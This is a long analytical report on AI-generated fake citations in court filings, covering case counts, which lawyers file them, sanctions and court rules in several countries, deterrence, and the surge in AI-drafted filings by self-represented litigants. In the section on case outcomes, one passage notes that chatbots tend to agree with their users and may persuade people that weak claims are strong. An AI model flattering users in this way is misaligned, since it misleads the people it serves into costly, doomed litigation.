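Charlotin's database counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, along with a few in which AI use remained unproven. A false citation reaches the database only if somebody notices it, the judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. If the parties settle first, there may be no decision. According to UNC Law Library, Charlotin listed 1,058 decisions for the United States by early June 2026, while the two big legal research services, Lexis and Westlaw, had put warnings on 889 and 797 respectively.

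Better detection can raise the count even when the number of false citations stays the same. After *Mata*, opponents and law clerks had a reason to look up unfamiliar cases, and some of the growth in 2025 must reflect this. The count could also fall, even if accuracy did not improve, if judges came to see fake citations as routine and stopped writing about them.

Recorded incidents are a very small share of all litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides roughly 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023 by the 955 American incidents then in the database, and gets about one incident for every 41,000 cases. Clio sells software to lawyers, and its comparison makes the problem look rarer than it is. Many of the cases, such as uncontested debt claims, never involved a legal brief, and the 955 incidents are only those that were caught. Checking every citation in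 a random sample of briefs would give a better measure, but no published study appears to have done this.

### Which lawyers file them?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50 per cent were solo practices and 40 per cent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56 per cent of the cases and defendants in 31 per cent. Court records named the AI tool in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT. The tools named also included Westlaw and Lexis products, which search real cases.

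These figures do not show that lawyers in small firms are more careless, because Pfefferkorn did not compare small firms' share of the errors with their share of all filings. Small firms handle a large part of American litigation, especially for individuals. Their lawyers do, however, have fewer colleagues to check a draft and less money for research subscriptions. Greater resources do not always prevent these errors. In April 2026 a big firm that advises OpenAI filed an urgent brief with more than 40 false citations, which the opposing lawyers caught, according to freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing*.

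Most of these lawyers seem to have been careless rather than deceitful. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who, after learning that one of his precedents was invented, promised that it would not happen again, then cited non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence. Someone who wanted to deceive a court would do better to misdescribe a real case, because a search would confirm that it existed.

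### When does a fabrication persuade?

A fabricated citation can change a ruling only if it supports a point that matters and nobody checks it in time. It makes no difference if real cases establish the same rule. The danger is greatest when real authority is missing, as it was for the lawyers in *Mata*, and Demir's results suggest that models are also likely to offer something false then. Readers may find it hard to spot a fake from the writing, just as listeners in the political experiments were poor at telling when a persuader's claims were false.

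In the space heater case, the manufacturer's lawyers would probably look up every precedent cited against their client. A fabricated citation is more likely to go unnoticed when the opponent has no lawyer or does not respond, particularly in a court where a busy judge signs orders drafted by the winning side.

That last practice led a Georgia trial court to issue an order that relied on nonexistent cases in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). The wife had asked the court to reopen her divorce, arguing that she had not received proper notice of it. The court refused in an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared. When the wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, the lawyer responded with a brief that cited more of them. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order and sent the case back for a new hearing.

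According to *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025), the ruling appears to be the first known in which a judge sided with someone who seemed to be relying on fake AI-generated cases. It shows that fake citations can pass through a court unnoticed, but not that they decided the outcome, because the trial judge might have refused the wife's request anyway. Judges have since withdrawn other orders containing false citations or quotations, but the best-known examples came from AI use inside the court, not from a party's brief.

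Fabricated citations that succeed are the least likely to be recorded in any database, so nobody knows how often they persuade anyone. Some may never reach a judge. For example, a letter demanding payment can cite made-up precedents, and a recipient without a lawyer may simply pay.

### Invented sources in expert evidence

Expert witnesses have made the same mistake with scientific literature. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), opponents of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes asked a federal court to block it. The state defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. After the law's challengers noticed, Hancock, who had used GPT-4o while drafting, explained that he had left himself notes to add citations and that the model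 had apparently replaced them with invented ones. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the errors were unintentional but excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected version.

Pfefferkorn's figures exclude experts, so they omit *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over song lyrics. In that case, a declaration by an Anthropic data scientist cited a real article with a false title and false authors because the company's lawyers had used its model, Claude, to format the reference.

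False sources in expert evidence can be harder for a court to catch than false precedents. Judges and their clerks know how to look up a case, but they depend on experts to tell them what the research shows. If the injured woman's engineer cited an invented study of heater fires, a Westlaw search would not expose the fabrication. The manufacturer would need its own engineer to search the technical literature, and it might settle before that happened.

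## What sanctions and rules have courts adopted, and are they working?

American judges could punish fabricated citations long before lawyers had chatbots. The penalties they can impose depend partly on what they can prove about the signer's state of mind, which matters because many people who file a false citation do not know it is false.

### What each penalty requires

Most judges start with Rule 11. An opponent who wants sanctions must first send the request to the other side and allow 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge can also act alone by issuing an order to show cause, which requires whoever signed the filing to explain why the court should not impose a penalty.

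When an opponent requests sanctions, carelessness is enough to justify them. Some federal appeals courts require more when a judge considers sanctions without a request, because the signer does not get 21 days to withdraw the filing. In those cases, New York's federal judges must find subjective bad faith, as Judge Katherine Polk Failla explained in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026). Lawyers act in bad faith if they know a case is fake, or if they know a citation is probably false and deliberately avoid checking it.

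Federal judges have an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings, but they usually must find bad faith to use it. Appeals courts disagree about whether negligence can ever be enough. In *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2026), lawyers for James McNair, a prisoner, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, lets judges dismiss a whole lawsuit over negligent conduct. The Court declined to hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Review Dismissal Of Inmate's 'Malicious' Suit*. Someone who files a careless brief may therefore face a harsher penalty in Atlanta than in New York.

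| Tool | What the court usually has to find |
|---|---|
| Rule 11, at an opponent's request | The signer made no reasonable inquiry |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | The same in some courts, bad faith or something close to it in others |
| Inherent power | Bad faith, though the Eleventh Circuit may accept negligence |
| Costs against a lawyer for needlessly prolonging a case | Unreasonable and vexatious conduct, which many courts treat as bad faith |
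| Referral to a disciplinary body | A possible breach of professional rules, which that body then investigates |
| Suspension from practising in the court | A breach of professional duties, which can include incompetence |
| Dismissal of a claim, or judgment against a defendant | Usually bad faith, and a reason to think milder penalties would fail |
| Contempt | Disobedience of a clear order, which must be wilful if the contempt is criminal |

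A costs order makes the wrongdoer pay the other side's legal expenses. Justia's *Sanctions Other Than Contempt* explains that judges who order costs under their inherent power may only compensate the opponent for actual losses. A fine isn't tied to those losses.

### From a training course to a lost case

OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) described the penalty in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, as the highest up to that point. The plaintiffs' three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). In December 2025, Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, partly because one plaintiff seemed to have helped produce the fakes.

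Clarke fined the lead lawyer $15,500, using an Oregon state court's rates of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. The opponents' costs and fees added $94,704, according to Mealey's report *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026), and made up most of the total of about $110,000. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that Clarke called the case a "notorious outlier".

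In *Flycatcher*, Steven Feldman's response to his mistake harmed his client more than the mistake did. Feldman represented Affable Avenue, a company accused of trademark infringement. In June 2025 he filed a brief in which 14 of about 60 cited cases did not exist. A co-defendant's lawyer noticed and gave him time to tell the judge himself, but he did not. When the court ordered him to show cause, he replied with a letter about the scribes of ancient Assyria, which included a quotation falsely attributed to *Mata*. He then filed a third document that cited another non-existent case.

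Before ending a case as a punishment, New York's federal judges consider whether the lawyer acted in bad faith and whether the misconduct hurt others, formed a pattern, was corrected or is likely to continue. Failla found that every factor counted against Feldman. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. She later ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

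Cooperation does not always bring leniency. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), court-appointed lawyer Steven Howe used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to draft briefs for a man appealing his sentence. The judges became suspicious because one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The briefs cited real cases but invented quotations from them, and claimed that one decision had reversed a longer sentence when it had upheld it.

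Howe admitted his error promptly and had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The Sixth Circuit still refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and sent its opinion to the officials who could discipline him. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The law firm Kegler Brown (2026) compares the ruling with one the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, issued four days earlier. The firm concludes that courts agree on the duty to check AI's work but not on how severely to punish lawyers who don't.

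Lawyers often catch false citations in their opponents' briefs, but their own briefs may contain them too. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's pay, both sides filed briefs with AI-generated errors. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock of Mississippi removed all four lawyers on 8 June 2026. She also imposed $8,000 in fines and barred two of them from practising in her district for two years, according to Mealey's report *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026). In *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania waited for the second side's brief to see whether both sides had cited falsely before it demanded an explanation from the first.

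An out-of-state lawyer usually needs a local lawyer to help with the case, and judges have differed on whether to punish these local lawyers. In *Couvrette*, the local lawyer had to pay 15 per cent of the costs and fees, about $14,200, because he had not taken a meaningful part in the case. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it anyway. Sparing lawyers who take responsibility encourages honesty, but it also weakens the reason for having a local lawyer check the brief.

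Courts have also penalized government lawyers. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal judge in North Carolina publicly reprimanded a former prosecutor who had knowingly filed an AI-drafted brief with invented quotations. The judge would normally have imposed a harsher penalty, but the man had already suffered professional consequences. In an Ohio case, a judge held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline (Mealey's, *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

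Many penalties are much milder. In May 2026, a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up checking procedures at her firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). WSBA notes that another Oregon firm avoided sanctions because it promptly admitted two fake citations and took its own steps to fix the problem.

### Disclosure, certification or existing duties

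Courts have also tried to prevent false citations with new rules. One of the first came in May 2023 from Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas. He required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked any text it produced.

Some courts require people to disclose AI use so that staff know which filings to check. Deciding what counts as use is difficult. A lawyer cited by heise online objects that law firms' standard software now includes AI, so almost every document would need a disclosure. Disclosure also cannot show whether the citations are real, and the people least likely to check their citations may also be the least likely to disclose.

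Florida's Supreme Court took a different approach in May 2026 with a rule, issued in case SC2026-0673, that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. The Eleventh Circuit noted in a July ruling that this duty falls on anyone who signs a court filing, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). The lawyer in that case would not explain where two non-existent opinions had come from. Because the duty concerns accuracy rather than AI use, the judges could strike parts of his brief, award fees and refer him for possible discipline without proving their suspicion that AI was involved.

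The Fifth Circuit decided it did not need a special rule. In 2023 it proposed a certificate like Starr's for appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but most of the lawyers who commented opposed it. The court dropped the plan in June 2024 and reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for checking their filings. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) it used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500. Magistrate Judge Jason A. Robertson of Oklahoma has taken a similar view. The guidelines for his courtroom, *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), state that Rule 11 covers everything that lawyers and self-represented litigants file.

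The Fifth Circuit's position is legally sound, since anyone who signs a filing under Rule 11 already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry. But a specific certificate could help people without legal training see what they have to check when they are about to file. It could also make bad faith easier to prove, because a lawyer who signs a statement that every case exists, knowing that nobody has checked, has made a false statement to the court, while one who only skips the check may have been careless.

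Courts can also put pressure on law firms, which can make checking routine. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery considered a brief whose "corrected" version still misdescribed the law. Delaware Litigation (2026) reports that the court cited a rule making firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' violations and ordered both the firm and the lawyer to explain under oath how they had used AI and what written policies the firm had at the time.

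### England, Australia and Canada

England's leading case is *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court considered two sets of false citations. In the first, a barrister cited five non-existent cases while representing a homeless man suing a London council. In the second, a businessman claiming about £89 million from a bank used AI to research the law himself, and his solicitor relied on the results. Eighteen of the 45 cases they cited did not exist.

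The judges said courts could respond with public criticism, costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They found enough evidence to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. They referred both lawyers to their regulators. Another judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs. English courts can make such an order for negligence, without proof of bad faith.

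The High Court also said that guidance on AI was not enough, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent misuse. In February 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, provisionally rejected a general duty to disclose AI use in written arguments because it thought a named lawyer's responsibility for the document was enough. For witness statements prepared for trial, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated or altered the witness's account. AI's influence on a witness's account is harder to check than a false precedent, because nobody can look up what the witness would have said without it.

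Since February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales in Australia has banned the use of generative AI to produce the content of witness statements and affidavits. Lawyers may use it for written submissions, but the author must confirm that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant, and may not rely on AI alone to check. In Victoria, the legal regulator restricted a solicitor's licence in August 2025 after he gave a family court a list of fake cases. He could no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money, and had to work under supervision for two years.

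Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration at the start of any document with AI-generated content. Since December 2024, Ontario has required whoever signs a written argument to certify that its authorities are authentic. In October 2025, a Quebec judge fined a self-represented man C$5,000 for citing non-existent authorities, more than many American lawyers have had to pay.

In November 2025, according to Charlotin, a court in Qatar found a lawyer in contempt and a German court reduced an expert's fee to zero.

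### Do penalties deter?

Recorded cases have grown since *Mata*, but case counts alone are not enough to judge whether sanctions work. AI use and detection have grown too, and better models could explain any future fall.

Figures in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), which come from Charlotin's database, suggest that penalties have become less common relative to recorded cases. Langham, writing for Maryland's bar association, nevertheless describes a continuing crackdown.

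| United States | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 524 | 668 |
| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Cases with a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |
| Cases involving lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |

Part of the drop may be due to timing, because some of the 2026 cases were probably still waiting for a decision on penalties. In Feldman's case, nearly eight months passed between his first false brief and the judgment against his client. Judges may also be letting minor cases go as they become routine. A shift towards self-represented litigants does not explain the drop, since the mix of offenders barely changed.

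The last row provides a rough test of deterrence. Lawyers are more likely than self-represented litigants to read about sanctions, and they can lose their licences. If penalties worked well, lawyers' share of the cases should have fallen, but it hardly changed. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than other people's.

The chance of a penalty probably matters more than its size. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much stronger evidence that likely punishment deters crime than that severe punishment does. Suppose, in a made-up example, that checking a brief takes $600 worth of a lawyer's time, that one unchecked brief in five contains a fake, and that one in ten of those leads to a $5,000 fine. Skipping the check saves $600 and risks an average fine of only $100 (0.2 × 0.1 ×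 $5,000). Doubling the fine would raise the average to $200. Catching and fining six in ten would raise it to $600, so even a lawyer who cared only about money would gain nothing by skipping the check.

To separate deterrence from the other causes, researchers would need to randomly sample briefs from before and after a rule change and check every citation in the same way, so that detection stays constant. They could compare filings in Florida's state courts with those in a similar state that kept its old rule. They would also need to estimate how many filers had used AI, perhaps through anonymous surveys, and count lawyers and self-represented litigants separately. If false citations became rarer in Florida while AI use rose equally in both states, the rule probably caused some of the decline.

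A second study could follow lawyers after their first offence and compare repeat rates among those who received a fine, a training order or a warning. The comparison would have to account for judges reserving heavier penalties for worse conduct. No one appears to have published either study.

### The case for harsher penalties, and whom they miss

One argument for severe sanctions is that false citations make work for other people. Someone can generate a brief in minutes, while the opponent and the judge may need hours to discover that its cases don't exist. If the usual fine is lower than the cost of checking many briefs properly, a busy lawyer can treat it as a business expense. Milder measures also fail with some people. Feldman kept filing false citations after warnings from another lawyer and Judge Failla, who concluded that ending the case was the only step she had left.

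But ending a case punishes the client, who may not have known how the lawyer wrote the brief. The law generally binds clients to what their lawyers do. Affable can try to recover its losses by suing Feldman, but such a suit is a poor substitute for a hearing, especially for a client who cannot afford a second lawyer. In *Couvrette*, the judge had a better reason to dismiss the claims because there was evidence that a plaintiff had taken part. Very heavy penalties could also encourage lawyers to hide mistakes they might otherwise admit.

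Self-represented litigants account for most recorded cases, and the usual penalties have little effect on them. They have no licence to suspend, and some cannot afford a fine. Of 50 decisions worldwide that Charlotin dated between 4 and 18 November 2025, 24 involved lawyers and 24 involved people representing themselves. Six of the lawyers' cases led to a fine or costs order, compared with only one of the others, for $100.

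Judges often have good reasons for this restraint. A person without a lawyer may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or how to look up a case. In one case listed by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a court spared a self-represented plaintiff but ordered the person to certify any future AI use, warning that "this leniency will not continue". Penalties can become severe when someone persists. In December 2025, an Ohio federal judge fined a man $1,500, dismissed his disability benefits case and restricted his future filings, though he had also repeatedly failed to appear (Mealey's, *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant*, 2025).

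Penalties may also drive people away from a tool that could help them. A Connecticut judge largely spared a father and daughter who practised law together from penalties, noting that the father had sworn not to use AI again, according to Mealey's report *Judge Declines Sanctions After Lawyer Swears Off Future AI Use* (2026). He could have avoided the false citations by looking up each case and still used AI to organise documents or improve his drafts. If the woman suing over the space heater gave up AI, she could lose the only legal help she can afford.

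## Is AI increasing the number of lawsuits and filings beyond what courts can read?

Many more Americans are suing in federal court without a lawyer than before ChatGPT appeared, and their cases generate more paperwork. Shah and Levy (2026) measured both changes in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, using records of more than 4.5 million civil cases and 46 million docket entries, each of which records one event in a case, such as a motion, a response or an order. They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation over a single product, which follow different patterns.

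### More plaintiffs without lawyers

For almost two decades, about 11 per cent of federal civil cases had a self-represented litigant. The share began to climb in the fiscal year that started in October 2023.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2022, average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

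eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a later count of 29,323 pro se filings for 2026 by May. At that pace, the year's total would exceed 2025's.

Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. Their cases rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. Cases with lawyers did not decline, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have hired a lawyer.

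Shah and Levy also divided 86 types of case into two groups, according to how often people had represented themselves before 2022. The share of people representing themselves rose sharply in the "simple" group, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely changed in the "complex" group, which includes patents, insurance and product liability. A well-organised account of what happened can help a plaintiff a lot in a discrimination case, but a patent case needs experts and months of discovery. The woman suing over the space heater has a product liability claim, so her case is in the complex group.

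Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise across about 2.8 million federal filings from 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33 per cent of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 16.94 per cent afterwards. The later figure isn't directly comparable with Shah and Levy's 16.8 per cent, because it averages nearly three years and counts only plaintiffs, while theirs covers 2025 alone and includes defendants. In the last quarter of Cohen-Sasson's data, the share was 22.3 per cent.

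### How many complaints contain AI-written text?

To check whether people were using AI, Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1 per cent of those from 2023, 3.5 per cent from 2024, 10.5 per cent from 2025 and 18 per cent from early 2026. Because each year's sample is small, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be from 13 to 24 per cent.

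Shah and Levy counted a complaint if Pangram gave it any chance of being AI-generated, so the 18 per cent includes documents that AI may only have polished. The complaints came from a public archive that depends on uploads, mostly from lawyers, journalists and researchers, and has relatively few complaints by self-represented people. The test therefore shows AI spreading through complaints in general, but cannot show that the additional plaintiffs used it.

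Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs about civil rights and other federal statutes. He scored each one on three features of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. After he subtracted the share of people who wrote that way before ChatGPT, the remaining increase was 13.9 per cent of free-form complaints and 4.3 per cent of those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI's style.

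Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal text, and that detectors often mistake non-native English speakers' writing for AI text. The single false alarm among 800 older complaints largely answers the first objection, but it is weaker evidence against the second because the archive contains few complaints written without a lawyer.

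Detectors may also miss a lot. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings in Charlotin's database of fabricated citations, since those filings almost certainly involved AI. They then estimated how many complaints in four state courts resembled those filings more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT.

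In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share of complaints written with AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The share was also above a third in San Francisco, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Both figures exclude debt collection cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the increase was steepest among self-represented litigants. These results matter because state courts handle nearly all American cases. But they only show how people write complaints, and the number of lawsuits could be just as high without AI.

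### Did AI cause the rise?

Shah and Levy do not claim that AI increased the number of filings. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there was no group of courts or litigants without it to compare against. They can only compare the years after its release with the stable years before, and other things also changed after the release.

In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, points to rising consumer debt and defaults, which could also bring more people to court without a lawyer. Self-represented filings grew by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession and before people had AI chatbots. Georgetown Law gives a much larger increase, 42 per cent between 2008 and 2012.

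The timing fits AI better than hardship. Even on the larger estimate, the recession raised filings by 42 per cent in four years, whereas they rose by 52 per cent in the two years from 2023 to 2025. The self-represented share stayed flat until 2023, although Georgetown Law argues that filings had been climbing since 2021, along with household debt. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards. This growth accelerated gradually, as one would expect if people were slowly learning to use a new tool.

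The mix of litigants also fits poorly with debt as the main cause. People who fall behind on payments usually get sued, so a debt crisis should produce more defendants without lawyers, but the number of such defendants in federal court fell. The share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver also fell, from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. That does not rule out hardship among people who earn too much for a waiver but too little to afford a lawyer.

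The faster growth in simple cases than in complex ones is less helpful as evidence. Shah and Levy read it as a sign of AI, but Georgetown Law points out that people with patents or shares to sue over tend to be rich enough to hire lawyers, which would also lead to more growth in simple cases.

Federal enforcement cuts may explain some of the growth in 2025. Georgetown Law notes that the Trump administration froze new civil rights litigation at the Justice Department and dropped or scaled back 42 consumer protection cases, leaving people to sue for themselves. Those cuts cannot account for 2024, when the share had already risen by three points.

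Tashea mainly asks whether AI produces lawsuits that would not otherwise exist. The clearest example is Vermont, where self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking a judge to order the government to decide their delayed applications. They had shared instructions online for filing in Vermont, whose court had a reputation for speed. Applicants who followed one widely read guide would have Microsoft Copilot draft the petition and then pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. AI was only one reason for the increase, and Vermont is too small to explain the national rise. But the example shows how a chatbot and shared instructions can help hundreds of people with the same grievance file lawsuits.

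AI therefore probably accounts for a substantial part of the national increase, but nobody has been able to say how much.

### Do these cases succeed?

The two papers appear to disagree about case outcomes. Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end, while Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI use fail more often.

| Outcome | All self-represented cases, before and after ChatGPT (Shah and Levy) | Complaints without and with signs of AI (Cohen-Sasson) |
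|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the court | 60% and 63% | 53.6% and 61.1% |
| Settled | 20% and 23% | Not compared |
| Won by the self-represented side | Under 1% in both periods | 8.4% and 6.4% of judgments |

Both findings can be true. Shah and Levy compared all cases before and after ChatGPT, including the many that show no trace of AI. Only about 18 per cent of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison had AI-flagged complaints. If those complaints were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, they would raise the overall dismissal rate by about 1.3 points (0.18 × 7.5), which other changes could easily hide.

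The two papers' win rates are not comparable, because Shah and Levy divided wins by all finished cases and Cohen-Sasson divided them by judgments alone. The gap Cohen-Sasson found is also too small to be meaningful, given that the flagged complaints won only three of 47 judgments. Both papers cover only finished cases, and Shah and Levy's outcome figures cover only those that ended within 180 days, so both may underrepresent stronger cases if those take longer.

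The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, but their cases were more likely to end before the defendant answered. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots write convincing legal prose more easily than they draw out the specific facts a judge needs. They also tend to agree with their users, so they may convince a person that a weak claim is strong, when a lawyer would often have advised that person not to sue.

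But his comparison cannot show that AI makes a given complaint worse. People with weak claims may rely on AI more because no lawyer would take their cases. His method also misses plaintiffs who rewrote a chatbot's draft in their own words, and they may be more careful than the plaintiffs it detects.

### How much more is there to read?

Self-represented cases filed between April and June 2025 produced 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than such cases did before ChatGPT. The number of cases rose by about 87 per cent, and the average number of entries per case rose by 38 per cent, from 16.9 to 23.3. Together, these increases multiplied the total by about 2.58 (1.87 × 1.38).

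Nobody has measured how long an entry takes to deal with, so the hours depend on an assumption.

| Average staff time per entry | 100 entries | 258 entries | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 | 22 | 13 |
| 15 minutes | 25 | 65 | 40 |
| 30 minutes | 50 | 129 | 79 |

Based on Shah and Levy's averages, each quarter's new self-represented cases used to generate about 1,030 early entries per court and now generate about 2,650. If each entry took 15 minutes, the additional 1,620 would take about 405 hours, most of one full-time employee's quarter. Some entries are scheduling notices that take seconds, while others are long motions. The court writes some entries itself, so the totals include more than what litigants file.

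Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, by 23 per cent. Lawyers may be using AI to write more, or they may have more to answer.

AI has reduced the time needed to write a motion far more than the time needed to answer one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a litigant once took eight hours to write a motion, and the opponent and the court together spend five hours answering and deciding it. Each hour of writing created about 40 minutes of work for others. If a chatbot cuts the writing time to half an hour, each hour of writing creates ten hours of work for them.

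Federal courts have not visibly slowed down. They finish about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did between 2015 and 2019. Judges and their staff may be working longer hours, handling routine entries faster or reading less carefully, but docket records don't show which. Some courts expect more strain, and Colorado's federal court is preparing for its civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026), though a surge in immigration petitions is also responsible.

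### Pressure that needs no convincing argument

A large volume of filings can change the outcome of a dispute even if nobody finds them persuasive, because the defendant has to pay lawyers to read and answer them, which makes settlement more attractive. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports an estimate by Kristin White, a lawyer at the employers' firm Fisher Phillips, that cases brought by people representing themselves with AI cost 10 to 15 per cent more to defend than a typical employment claim. These plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over documents. Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw, another firm that defends companies, described getting responses to her filings within an hour.

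Suppose someone with a weak claim sues the heater manufacturer for $100,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of winning, so the claim is worth $5,000 on average. If the defence would cost $60,000, the company saves money by settling for anything below $65,000. If the defence costs 15 per cent more, that limit rises to $74,000, although the claim is no stronger. Mohamed and Curran (2026), in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, advise businesses not to pay weak claims automatically, because doing so invites copycats. A company that expects many similar claims has good reason to follow that advice, but a small business facing a single lawsuit may prefer to pay.

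All three lawyers' firms defend companies and have an interest in portraying the problem as serious. No study appears to have measured whether defendants now pay more for weak claims. Shah and Levy found that settlements in self-represented cases rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, but some of those payments surely went to people with good claims.

Defendants who win may not recover all their legal costs. One man sued the internet company Verisign and the body that oversees domain names, claiming a right to addresses such as "a.com". The defendants' lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for the time they had spent dealing with his fake citations and repetitive motions, and the judge awarded about $66,000. The man appealed with a 456-page brief, most of it motions he had already filed, and said he was training five other people to bring similar suits.

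Companies can also file large numbers of lawsuits against individuals. Georgetown Law points to evidence that debt collectors are using AI in state courts, where they often win because the people they sue never respond. Cheaper drafting would let them file more of these claims without improving them.

Overloaded courts may also miss mistakes. John Browning, a former Texas appeals judge, told Belanger that heavy dockets could lead to more orders like the one in the Georgia divorce case, even in criminal cases. Speakers quoted in Saxena (2026), *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, said some state judges already handle more than 100 cases in a morning, which leaves less than two minutes per case if the morning lasts three hours.

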